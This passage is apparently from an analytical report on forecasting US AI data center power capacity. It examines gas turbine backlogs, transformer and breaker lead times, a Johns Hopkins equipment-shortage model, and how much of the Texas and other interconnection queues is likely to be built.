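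These shares matter a great deal for forecasting total US data center capacity, but less for forecasting the largest single site, because one site needs few turbines relative to world output. A 5 GW campus, about four times the size of the largest in September 2026, would take a quarter of one year's production at GE Vernova's target rate.

### Rated and dependable gigawatts

The campus would need more than 5 GW of turbines. Makers rate their machines at 15 °C and sea level. Hot air is thinner, so less of it passes through the turbine. A machine can lose a tenth or more of its output on a summer afternoon, when the data center's cooling also draws the most power. Turbines also stop for maintenance and breakdowns, so a site that makes its own power needs spare units.

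A data center that needs 1,000 MW at all times might buy turbines rated at 50 MW each. If heat cuts each turbine's output to 42.5 MW, the site needs 24 of them. With two spares it needs 26, or 1,300 MW of rated capacity. A forecaster who assumed that these turbines supplied a 1,300 MW data center would overestimate the compute by 30%. A site connected to the grid can share spare capacity with other users, so it needs less of its own.

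Combined-cycle plants use the gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine and adds roughly half as much power again. If a maker's gigawatts cover only the gas turbine, the order book will understate the finished plant's output. The mix of products therefore matters, and it changes from quarter to quarter. GE Vernova's orders in the second quarter of 2026 included 52 heavy-duty turbines and 61 aeroderivative units, which are smaller machines based on jet engines.

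A delivered turbine also supplies no power until its owner has connected it to a gas pipeline and a step-up transformer.

### The boom and bust of 1998 to 2004

American power companies last bought turbines on this scale around the year 2000. Regulators had opened wholesale electricity markets to competition, and independent producers such as Calpine and Mirant ordered turbines in bulk, sometimes before they had sites for them. In 2002 developers added about 57 GW of gas-fired capacity in the United States, a record for gas, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

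By then, so many new plants had opened that wholesale power prices had fallen, while gas had become more expensive. Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 made lenders wary of the whole industry. Power companies postponed or cancelled turbine orders, and by 2004 annual additions of gas capacity had dropped to less than half of the 2002 level. Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003 and Calpine in 2005.

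Dividing backlog by output in 2001 would have given a roughly correct forecast for the next two years, because many of those turbines were built and switched on. It would have failed for later years, because the backlog for those years consisted of projects whose owners could still withdraw. Today's reservations for 2030 and 2031 are in a similar position.

The makers were left with more factory capacity than orders. World demand averaged only about 30 GW a year in the decade before the pandemic, by Cavada's account. The United States alone had added nearly twice that in 2002. In 2017 Siemens, which then still owned the turbine business, estimated that the industry could build about 400 large turbines a year but that the world would buy about 110, and it announced thousands of job cuts.

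That history helps explain how the companies are expanding now. GE Vernova is mostly fitting new machines into its existing plants, with about 325 installed by mid-2026 and 400 expected by the end of the year. Mitsubishi intends to double its capacity from the 2024 level, but its finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said this did not mean it was immediately seeking twice as many orders. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, said GE Vernova's increase to 30 GW would depend on firming up future orders. If Sutton is right, the 30 GW column in the table above shows a plan the company can still drop.

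### Two meanings of a long backlog

If two factories each have 100 GW of orders and make 20 GW a year, the rule gives both a waiting time of five years. Suppose the first can't expand, so it delivers 100 GW over those five years. The second raises output by 20% a year, so it clears its backlog in less than four years and delivers about 149 GW in five. A forecaster who took the long backlog as a sign of scarce power would be badly wrong about the second factory, because its output is growing.

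A backlog alone doesn't show whether supply is fixed or about to rise, because the orders that lengthen the queue also persuade manufacturers to expand. GE Vernova's orders and reservations more than doubled in a year, from 55 GW in mid-2025 to 116 GW, and the company responded by planning to increase output. This improved the outlook for supply in 2030, even though lead times had lengthened.

Shipments are the most direct way to tell the two situations apart. If they stay flat while orders pile up, something other than demand is limiting production. The evidence from mid-2026 is mixed. GE Vernova signed agreements for almost seven times as much capacity as it shipped in the second quarter. Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW against 15 GW of new orders, but it has added production capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025. The queue was still growing at both companies, though supply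 appeared to be growing too at Siemens Energy.

Prices are useful only in combination with output, because competition for slots raises them whether or not the factory can expand. High prices with flat output point to a factory that can't expand, while falling prices with rising output would mean the shortage was ending. Prices have been strong so far. In late 2025 GE Vernova was charging more for reservations than for the orders already on its books, according to Statementdog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese transcript of its earnings call. If those reservations become orders at the agreed prices, the company has a good reason to build more capacity.

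Cancellations would be the earliest warning of another bust, and the arithmetic above implies few of them in mid-2026. Separate figures from the makers on lapsed reservations would help, since a reservation costs less to abandon than an order.

Investment is the hardest of these signs to interpret. GE Vernova doubled its share buyback program to $20 billion in October 2026, and Siemens Energy announced an additional buyback of up to €9 billion, as Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reported. The buybacks may mean that the companies doubt the boom will last, since they could have put more of that money into factories. But Cavada said the bottleneck was the capacity of the whole supply chain, not capital, and a larger assembly hall would add little output if suppliers of parts can't keep up. Higher prices are also drawing in competitors. Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S.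 Gas Turbine Market* (2026) reports that Ansaldo Energia of Italy has returned to the US market.

Turbine supply looks likely to rise through 2028, because manufacturers have installed most of the new machines and have the orders to use them. The increase planned for 2030 is much less certain. GE Vernova's forecasts of its backlog have so far been too low. In October 2025, Utility Dive reported, Strazik expected about 70 GW by December, but the total reached 83 GW by GE Vernova's count. Demand has been easier to underestimate than to overestimate in this boom, as it probably was in 2000.

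Even if total supply stopped growing, AI developers would not necessarily be the buyers left without turbines. Siemens Energy says customers will pay a premium for faster delivery, above all for data centers. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said so much capacity had gone to data centers and to the United States that many other buyers had put off their decisions. A developer who reserved early or can outbid others may therefore have a much shorter wait than the one a maker quotes to new customers.

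## What do transformer and switchgear lead times show?

Transformer manufacturing is more fragmented than turbine manufacturing. The Congressional Research Service cites an Energy Department count of 34 manufacturers in the US market for distribution transformers alone. Forecasters therefore rely mostly on surveys of lead times, and most of the US figures come from one consultancy, Wood Mackenzie.

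### The figures by type of equipment

The table gives the latest public averages. Most come from Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025, as summarized in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The figure for high-voltage breakers is older, and comes from Wood Mackenzie analyst Boucher in *The challenge of growing electricity demand in the US*. The figure for distribution transformers is a consultancy's estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites.

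| Equipment | Average lead time | Price change | Demand growth since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 128 weeks (Q2 2025) | +77% since 2019 | 119% |
| Generator step-up transformers | 144 weeks (Q2 2025) | +45% since 2019 | 274% |
| Distribution transformers | 30 weeks (Q2 2025) | up to +95% since 2019 | 34% |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 151 weeks (Q4 2023) | +47% since 2021 (all breakers) | not given separately |
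| Medium-voltage switchgear | 44 weeks (Q2 2025, all switchgear) | +50% since 2021 | not given separately |

The rise in power transformer prices is the best-established number here, because three sources roughly agree on it. Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) cites an engineer at the contractor Burns & McDonnell who put the rise at about 80% over five years. The government price index that the Congressional Research Service uses rose about 40% from 2020 to 2024 after adjusting for inflation, or close to 70% without the adjustment.

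Prices are a poor guide to which equipment is scarcest, though. Step-up transformers had the largest rise in demand but the smallest rise in price. Some distribution transformers nearly doubled in price even though the wait for them has shortened. Material costs are part of the reason. The Energy Department found that transformer prices have moved with the price of electrical steel since 2021.

Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026) says demand for step-up transformers has "nearly tripled", but a 274% rise is nearly a quadrupling.

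Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand for power transformers and 10% short for distribution transformers. Deliveries have grown quickly despite the shortage, so the 30% shortfall is not a sign of stagnant supply. If power transformer demand is 2.19 times its 2019 level and suppliers meet 70% of it, they deliver about 1.5 times the 2019 demand.

High-voltage breakers get too little attention. Their average wait more than doubled in the year to late 2023, reaching 151 weeks, longer than the wait for power transformers. A developer with a transformer on site could still be waiting for a breaker. The 151-week figure is now three years old.

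### Old surveys in new articles

The survey's lead times of 128 and 144 weeks describe the spring of 2025, but later articles often present them as current. In June 2026, *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*, an article by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, used them to report a record high. In August, Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* said that large transformers "now average" 128 weeks. RTO Insider's *Transform the physical energy system to unleash its digital transition* dates the survey correctly but gives 143 weeks, not 144, for step-up transformers.

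According to Boucher, the average wait for a power transformer rose from about 78 weeks in early 2022 to 127 weeks at the end of 2023, then rose by only one week over the next year and a half to reach its record. Nearly all of the increase therefore came before 2024, and before most of the current boom in AI data centers. The evidence for a plateau isn't conclusive, because according to 赵, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, reported that waits passed 120 weeks only in 2024 and were still rising in 2025.

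Figures from 2026 don't show how lead times have changed since. In April Wood Mackenzie put lead times for data center electrical equipment at 18 to 36 months (78 to 156 weeks), according to Marshall (2026), in *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*. That range is wide enough to fit a rise, a fall or no change. Most other recent figures are upper limits. A PwC consultant told Reuters in May that queues stretched up to four years for "some high-capacity units". In October Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid*, an opinion piece that took the PwC figure from another magazine, repeated it without the word "some". In November Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) put the wait at more than three years for some orders.

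Even experts have disagreed about whether a quoted lead time was an average or a maximum. Wood Mackenzie's figures for late 2023 and after are averages. But the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, presumed in its draft report *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) that a 120-week figure in an earlier Wood Mackenzie article was the maximum.

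### Why published waits differ so much

The baselines differ even more than the current figures. 赵 gives 12 to 16 weeks as the normal wait before the pandemic. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* gives 24 to 30 months, citing the research firm Sightline Climate. A wait of 128 weeks is 8 to 11 times the first baseline but hardly an increase over the second.

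Size probably explains most of this. A factory can turn out small standard units in a few months, but it has to design most very large ones individually. The figure of 12 to 16 weeks is plausible for small units, and 24 to 30 months is plausible for very large ones. Both sources compare unlike things. 赵 compares the short baseline with the current wait for large units, and Tom's Hardware compares a typical wait before 2020 with a current maximum of five years.

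The average lead time can also rise over time because large units make up more of the orders. Suppose medium-sized units take 100 weeks and large ones take 200. If large units are a fifth of orders, the average is 120 weeks. If they become two-fifths, the average rises to 140 weeks, although no buyer is waiting longer for the same unit. Something like this could easily have happened in the United States as demand shifted toward large transformers.

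Lead times also depend on when the count starts. Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers from several manufacturers, told POWER Magazine that there was no shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months. But he counts from the approval of the initial engineering drawings, after the buyer has chosen a supplier and agreed on a design. He also profits from persuading buyers to look beyond the big manufacturers. Still, he plausibly explains the gap by saying that utilities buy from approved lists of suppliers, which may leave out smaller factories with free capacity.

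As with turbines, a developer who reserved early can wait less than the average lead time. Reuters reports that developers often buy transformer production slots well in advance, sometimes without a specific project.

A new buyer without a reserved production slot will probably wait two to three years for a large transformer. With a lead time of 128 weeks, an order placed at the start of December 2026 would arrive in May 2029. Epoch AI finds that developers can build gigawatt-scale sites in about two years, so the leading developers must be ordering transformers before they break ground or getting them faster than the average buyer.

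### What limits production

A transformer's core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. Mills roll and heat this steel so that its crystals line up, which lets it magnetize easily in one direction and waste less energy as heat. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer. Scrap can't quickly replace new steel because ordinary remelting destroys the alignment.

US factories can import the steel or the finished cores, but tariffs make both expensive. Utility Dive reports that for years Asian mills avoided a 25% tariff by selling steel to Mexico and Canada, where manufacturers made it into cores for American buyers. Monthly core imports grew from $10 million in 2018 to more than $40 million in 2025, according to EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. In August 2025 the Commerce Department extended a 50% tariff to cores and to the cut sheets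 inside them. The tariff raises transformer costs more than it limits production, and AI developers can afford the increase.

Some smaller parts may be harder to replace, such as bushings, the insulated sleeves that carry high-voltage conductors through the wall of a transformer's tank. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year lead times for bushings, based on an interview with the chief executive of Trench Group, which makes them. If that is typical, a transformer factory without bushings in stock can't deliver in Tarver's 12 to 14 months, even if it has enough steel.

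Tap changers are switches that adjust the voltage of a running transformer by changing how many turns of wire are in use. The evidence that they are in short supply is weaker. Qualitrol, which sells transformer monitoring equipment, lists tap changer makers' backlogs among the things to watch through 2028, but gives no lead time.

Manufacturers can't quickly solve a labor shortage by spending more. Suppliers of distribution transformers told the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, that their two main constraints were the size of their factories and the need to hire and train workers. The Department of Energy also mentions difficulty keeping skilled staff.

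New factories usually take two to three years. The table lists the main US plants on the way.

| Plant | Product | Investment | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | large power transformers | $150 million at first | 2026 or early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | three-phase transformers | $340 million | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | large power transformers | $457 million | 2028 |
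| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | small and medium power transformers | $528 million | 2029 |

The Mississippi plant may matter most for data centers. It will double Hitachi's US production of small and medium-sized power transformers (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). The plant will make transformers rated from 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA of capacity can carry at most one megawatt, so a 1 GW campus supplied by the largest of these would need at least seven, plus spares. But construction starts only in late 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*), so the plant can't supply any site that opens before 2029.

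Boucher wrote that manufacturers hesitate to expand because the surge in demand may last only a few years and leave them with idle factories, as happened to turbine makers after 2002. Manufacturers have since committed nearly $2 billion to North American plants, which suggests that long-term contracts have partly eased this worry.

### The Johns Hopkins forecast of a shortage

In November 2026, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) of Johns Hopkins University forecast that US equipment shortages would begin in 2027 and become acute by 2030. Their paper, *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, covers transformers and the electronics that connect solar panels, wind turbines, batteries, data centers and vehicle chargers to the grid. They modeled whether there would be enough metal to make this equipment, rather than using lead times or factory capacity,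 because manufacturers keep much of that information private.

The model first calculates how much equipment the country needs each year:

equipment needed = equipment for new power plants and loads + replacements for worn-out equipment

Each new gigawatt of generation needs 5.67 gigavolt-amperes (GVA; 1 GVA is 1,000 MVA) of transformers: 1.1 to step up the voltage at the plant, 2.25 for transmission and 2.32 for distribution. Each new gigawatt of data center load needs 1.25 GVA of transformers on site, plus backup power equipment. To estimate replacements, Yao and Dvorkin assume that half of all transformers fail within about 46 years, or 39 years in a harsher case.

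The second step sets a limit for each of ten materials in each year:

material per GVA × GVA built, summed over all equipment ≤ material available

A GVA of ordinary transformers contains about 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper. To estimate supply, Yao and Dvorkin use a world trade database to trace metals to makers of electrical machinery, then assign 4.6% of that flow to the equipment in the study. When metal runs short, the model first allocates it to keep production of the different types of equipment in proportion where possible. It then prioritizes grid transformers, followed by equipment for power plants, and finally equipment for data centers and vehicle chargers.

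The table shows the share of demand that the model leaves unmet.

| Equipment | Moderate growth, 2027 | Moderate growth, 2030 | High growth, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equipment | 7% | 16% | 28.5% |
| Grid transformers | none | none | 14.5% |
| Equipment at data centers and vehicle chargers | 53% | 57% | 67% |

Copper runs out first, in 2027, and steel and nickel come close to their limits by 2030. A trade disruption that cut off 70% of the materials supplied by less reliable partner countries would widen the 2030 gap in grid transformers from 14.5% to 25%.

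The 2027 date for the shortage depends heavily on one jump in the model's inputs. In the moderate scenario, equipment demand almost doubles, from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027. The model shows a copper surplus in 2026, so this jump creates the shortage. Real orders across an industry rarely double in a year.

The results are also very sensitive to the 4.6% share. Yao and Dvorkin tested the lowest and highest shares in ten years of US data. The high-growth shortfall in 2030 was 37% at the lowest share, 4.15%, and 21% at the highest, 4.99%. About 8% more metal would therefore eliminate a quarter of the shortfall. Equipment makers could probably attract that much by paying more, but the model doesn't include prices.

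Some of the published quantities are hard to reconcile. In the model's high-growth scenario, 631.5 GVA of grid transformers are built in 2030. At 66 tons of copper per GVA, they would contain about 42,000 tons, but the paper gives 9,200 tons as the copper used to manufacture this equipment that year. The two figures may cover different stages of production. Still, the result depends heavily on copper, so a gap of more than fourfold is a reason to distrust the exact percentages.

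For frontier AI, the order in which buyers get equipment matters more than any of these numbers. In the model, data centers are supplied last, but the market is likely to supply them early. Dvorkin told Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, that transformers will go first "to whoever can pay the highest premium". The 67% gap therefore doesn't show how many data centers will go without equipment. In a real shortage of this size, utilities and solar developers would probably be hit harder than the model implies, and AI developers less hard. Yao and Dvorkin describe the numbers as indicators of how shortages could develop, not as forecasts.

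Press coverage introduced further errors. Tuddenham reported that the country would be 30% short of equipment other than transformers, but the 28.5% figure includes transformers, and the gap without them is about 78%. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Tuddenham and Trapnell, 2026) also attributed up to two-thirds of the shortage to data centers. That may be a misreading of the table's 67%, which is the unmet share of demand at data centers and vehicle chargers. Those two uses directly account for only about 15% of the total shortfall, although data centers also create some of the demand for power plants and lines. Both articles give current lead times of more than two years, up from about six months. The paper's source for that comparison is a 2024 report on distribution transformers, for which the average wait had dropped to 30 weeks by mid-2025.

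### Signs that the shortage is easing

Average waits for distribution transformers fell from about two years in 2024 to 30 weeks a year later, which shows that a severe shortage of electrical equipment can ease quickly when the product is small and many factories make it. But Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of one type, the three-phase pad-mounted transformers that sit at ground level and feed large buildings, to get worse because data centers and factories are buying so many.

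The evidence of easing is indirect for large power transformers. If lead times stay flat while backlogs grow, output must be growing at about the same rate. Demand for power transformers has grown about 14% a year since 2019, so a steady wait of 127 or 128 weeks would be hard to explain unless deliveries had also grown quickly or some buyers had given up.

Much of that growth comes from abroad. Boucher estimates that domestic factories meet only about a fifth of US transformer demand, so a forecast that counted only new American factories would miss most of the supply. In March 2026 Astor Enerji of Turkey said it had contracts to ship $769 million of power transformers to four US companies by 2028. LS Electric of South Korea has a $312 million contract with a utility to supply a large data center in the southeastern United States between 2027 and 2029. Imports from China have also risen sharply.

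Demand growth may also be slowing. According to EEPower, Wood Mackenzie expected demand in 2026 to exceed the 2024 level by 21% for power transformers and 16% for step-up transformers. That is growth of about 10% and 8% a year, compared with averages of 14% and 25% since 2019. Solar and wind farms account for much of the demand for step-up transformers, and Congress has cut the tax credits that support them. Fewer orders from those projects would leave more factory slots for gas plants and data centers.

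Michael Novev of Burns & McDonnell told Reuters that current expansions were unlikely to end the shortage fully within five years. *Solving the Gridlock*, by the US energy research group RMI, similarly concludes that the announced factories will help but won't be enough. But both judgments are about the whole country, and a shortage that lasts until 2031 for rural utilities could end much earlier for the buyers who pay most.

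### How much data centers buy

Data centers accounted for less than 2% of US spending on power equipment at the start of the decade. Wood Mackenzie expects them to reach 40% by 2030, as their purchases rise from $20 billion to $65 billion a year. In Yao and Dvorkin's model, equipment at data centers makes up only about 4% of the capacity that the country needs in 2030 under moderate growth. Wood Mackenzie counts dollars, while Yao and Dvorkin count electrical capacity, including that of the several grid transformers that power passes through between a plant and a user. The 40% figure is a better guide to data centers' bargaining power, and the 4% figure is a better guide to their physical demand for metal, though it leaves out the grid equipment that utilities buy because of them.

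Recent sales support the idea of a rapid rise. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Hubbell, a US equipment maker, sold over 80% more to data centers in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while its sales to utilities slowed somewhat. Sales in the division that serves data centers grew 22%, excluding acquisitions. If the division's other sales did not shrink, data centers made up at most about 27% of its sales a year earlier and at most about 40% now.

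The growth Wood Mackenzie forecasts is still much slower than the trend at the largest AI sites. Equipment spending would rise from $20 billion to $65 billion, which is 27% to 34% a year, depending on whether the growth starts in 2025 or 2026. IT power at the largest site has been growing 2.3-fold a year. At that rate it would multiply by 28 in four years, while equipment spending rose 3.25-fold. Both could happen only if the largest site's share of the equipment became nearly nine times as large as it is now, or if each dollar bought much more capacity, which is unlikely because prices are rising.

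## How much of an interconnection queue gets built?

A data center with its transformers and switchgear in place still needs permission to draw power from the grid. Large users such as data centers join one interconnection queue to draw power, and developers of power plants and batteries join another to supply it. News reports often treat the size of the interconnection queue as a measure of what is coming, but a gigawatt is possible demand in the first queue and possible supply in the second.

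Even careful writers mix up interconnection requests from power plants with those from data centers. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) mentions that applicants withdrew 72% of the requests made since 2000. That figure matches the record for power plants, and nobody has a similar one for data centers.

### From request to connection

A power plant developer first files a request with the grid operator or utility. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new plant attached, looks for lines and transformers that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. The developer then decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point, according to Works in Progress. If the developer continues, the operator works out how to connect the plant physically and gives a second estimate. The two sides then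 sign an interconnection agreement, which sets the operating terms and divides the costs, and the utility starts on the upgrades.

When a project withdraws from the queue, the operator may have to repeat the studies for many later projects, because each study assumes that the upgrades assigned to earlier projects will exist. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm that was already running when its upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after a restudy.

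For years a place in this queue cost very little. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, changed that with Order 2023. Developers must now put larger deposits at risk and control 90% of the land they need before they apply. Operators study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal disrupts the others less.

Large electricity users go through similar steps, but the rules differ between utilities. In Texas, they apply to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, which supplies about 90% of the state's electricity. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires them to document that they control their site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept terms for cutting their use when the grid is short of power.

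ERCOT used to study these requests one at a time. That process suited 40 to 50 projects, but 225 requests arrived in 2025, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). ERCOT therefore designed a group study for users of 75 MW or more and named the first round Batch Zero. According to LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process* (2026), an anonymous guide to the new rules, the study allocates each project an amount of power, which becomes firm only when the user signs an agreement and makes a financial commitment. The last step is energization, when the utility switches on the supply.

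### What happened to past power plant requests

The best record of the power plant queue is *Queued Up*, a yearly study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. According to the American Public Power Association's account of the July 2026 edition, 2,061 GW of generation and storage was waiting at the end of 2025, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW two years earlier. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect from 2000 to 2020, 13% had come online by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn.

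Berkeley Lab follows each year's applicants as a group:

completion rate = capacity that applied that year and now operates ÷ all capacity that applied that year

It then pools the years for the headline figure, excluding the most recent five because too many of those projects are still undecided. Even so, 12% of the older group has no outcome yet, so the final completion rate could be anywhere from 13% to 25%. If the undecided projects turn out like the others, it will be about 15%.

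The completion rate is measured from when projects apply, so it is probably too low for the projects waiting now. Many of the weakest projects have already withdrawn, and 536 GW, more than a quarter of the waiting capacity, has a draft or signed interconnection agreement.

Large projects fail more often than small ones. The previous edition of *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025) found that 19% of requests from 2000 to 2019 had led to an operating plant, but only 13% of the capacity had. For gas plants, the figures were 30% and 17%. Completion rates also vary by region, with Texas completing 22% of the capacity that applied and New York 8%. The Texas Tribune reported the 22% as the share of "projects" that get built, but the share of projects is above 25%. Applying either Texas figure to data centers would be a worse mistake, because both describe power plants.

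The typical wait from request to operation is now more than five years in the regions that have data. Rand and colleagues report a median of 55 months for plants finished in 2024, up from 22 months for those finished in 2008. These medians cover only completed projects. More than half of the 2024 sample came from Texas, which is faster than most regions, so a new applicant elsewhere could easily wait longer.

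Much of that time passes after the developer signs an interconnection agreement. For plants completed in 2024, the median gap between signing and starting operation was 35 months. A developer who ordered a step-up transformer on the day of signing, at the average lead time of 144 weeks, would have waited 33 of those months for it. Rand and colleagues also attribute the delay to permits, power sales contracts and unfinished transmission lines. A forecaster who adds equipment lead times to the full queue wait will count some of the same months twice.

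### How rule changes move the total

The power plant queue shrank by a fifth between 2023 and 2025, but developers' interest in building did not fall by that much. Developers withdrew more than 700 GW in 2024 and more than 750 GW in 2025, partly because new deposit and land requirements made weak projects expensive to keep. New requests also fell, but California's grid operator accepted none in 2024.

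PJM, which runs the largest US grid, is the extreme case. It stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 while it worked through its backlog. Its queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Then 715 new projects totaling more than 200 GW qualified for the first round under the new rules. Most of the change came from closing and reopening the queue, so the total would have misled a forecaster who used it to estimate supply.

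Trackers also report different totals for the same date. Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes* puts the total at the end of 2025 at about 1,971 GW, which is 90 GW below Berkeley Lab's figure, even though Interconnection.fyi helps collect Berkeley Lab's data. For June 2026, Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives 1,919 GW and S&P Global (2026) gives 1,740 GW. Both gaps are larger than the roughly 50 GW of queued capacity that started operating in all of 2025.

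Short-term changes are even noisier. Interconnection.fyi (2026) counted 55.5 GW of withdrawals in one two-week period of 2026, again more than entered operation in a year. It attributes part of the swing in new requests to operators updating their data on an uneven schedule.

### Why large users have no comparable record

Berkeley Lab can calculate completion rates because grid operators publish their lists of power plant requests and FERC has regulated those requests for more than twenty years. Large electricity users mostly apply to local utilities under state rules. Many of those utilities publish no project list, and a request to one utility may have passed tests that another doesn't apply. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia's data center district, still studies large users' requests one at a time. In July 2026 the governor's office asked state regulators to make Dominion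 study them in groups, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*.

In June 2026 FERC ordered grid operators to justify their rules for large users, and six of them answered in August, Interconnection.fyi reports. This process may eventually produce comparable data, though it will help less with Texas because FERC's interconnection rules don't cover ERCOT.

The requests are also too new for anyone to know what share will be built. If Berkeley Lab applied its five-year rule to data centers, it could not publish a rate for 2026 applicants until the end of 2031. Data centers take less time to build than power plants, so a useful figure might come sooner, but not soon enough for a forecast of the next two or three years.

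### The Texas queue

Texas publishes more data than most states, and its total has grown very fast. Each figure in the data center column below is the total multiplied by the reported data center share, except for October 2025, when only the data center figure is available.

| Date | All large users | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | not given | 143.5 GW |
| April 2026 | over 410 GW | about 357 GW |
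| Mid-2026 | over 438 GW | about 390 GW |
| August 2026 | about 474 GW | about 427 GW |

The mid-2026 figure comes from ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), which gives the grid's record peak demand as 85.5 GW. The August figure comes from a letter by Governor Greg Abbott, described in Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). By then, data center requests in Texas alone totaled more than eight times the roughly 50 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI expect all US AI to have in 2030.

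Interconnection requests, taken at face value, raise ERCOT's forecast of peak demand in 2032 to about 368 GW, but ERCOT says that forecast is wrong, according to ABC13 Houston. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) cites an ERCOT projection of 175 GW for the same year, which implies less than a third as much growth from today's record peak.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, classify 311 GW of the Texas demand as phantom, meaning data centers they don't consider real projects. That leaves about 100 GW of the full 410 GW, or about 46 GW if only data center requests are counted. SemiAnalysis tracks sites through filings and satellite images and sells the results, so outsiders can't check how it sorted each request.

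Other estimates are nearer the lower figure. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a BloombergNEF estimate of the capacity exposed to a recent state audit. Crosier and colleagues assume that data center demand in Texas will grow by 6 GW a year, or 36 GW over six years, a compromise between ERCOT's adjusted figures and those that utilities supply. These estimates measure somewhat different things, but each is a small fraction of the queue.

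### Phantom requests

Some phantom requests are speculative. A landowner or new developer applies before finding a customer, hoping to sell a site with a place in the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite Data City, a 5 GW campus in Texas whose developer promised the first 300 MW in 2026. They found no sign of construction in satellite images and no news of the project since the announcement.

Other requests are duplicates, like double orders for turbines. A company that needs one site may apply in five places and build wherever it gets power first, so at most a fifth of the capacity it requests can become a data center. Every company could therefore get the site it wanted even if the completion rate is low, so the phantom share doesn't measure how many AI projects will fail.

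Slow studies make both problems worse. The longer developers wait for an answer, and the less they can predict the cost of connecting, the more reason they have to file extra requests, which slow the studies further.

Senate Bill 6 should discourage some speculative filings, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say that these have started to slow. The total still rose by about 64 GW between April and August 2026. The $100,000 fee can't be much of a deterrent by itself. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene will cost well over $40 billion, so the fee is less than a 400,000th of that, and a developer could file ten requests for a million dollars. Proof that the developer controls the land is probably the stronger filter, because land is harder to duplicate than an application.

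In August 2026 Abbott went further and ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. ERCOT delayed Batch Zero in response (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The audit examines how mature each project is, who owns it, and how it would affect the grid and water supply, according to the law firm Pillsbury. ERCOT had to vet about 300 projects in Batch Zero, nine-tenths of them data centers, and expected none to move forward before mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. If the audit removes a few hundred gigawatts of phantom requests, the Texas queue could shrink as abruptly as PJM's did, even if no one abandons a real data center.

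### Discounting a queue by stage

A better method than applying one rate to the whole queue is to divide it by stage and give each stage its own rate:

expected capacity = sum over all stages of (capacity at that stage × share of it that developers will complete)

Berkeley Lab's data give a completion rate for one stage of the queue, after developers sign an interconnection agreement. Of the power plant capacity with agreements signed from 2000 to 2021, 42% was operating by the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn 43%, and the rest was still pending. Excluding the pending capacity, about half was operating.

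The example below applies the method to the 410 GW in Texas's queue in April 2026. The split between stages is invented for illustration. The completion rates are also guesses, except the middle rate for signed agreements, which is taken from the power plant figure.

| Stage | Assumed capacity | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 250 GW | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Under study | 110 GW | 5% | 15% | 35% |
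| Signed agreement | 40 GW | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Under construction | 10 GW | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| **Expected capacity** | **410 GW** | **28.5 GW** | **58 GW** | **113.5 GW** |

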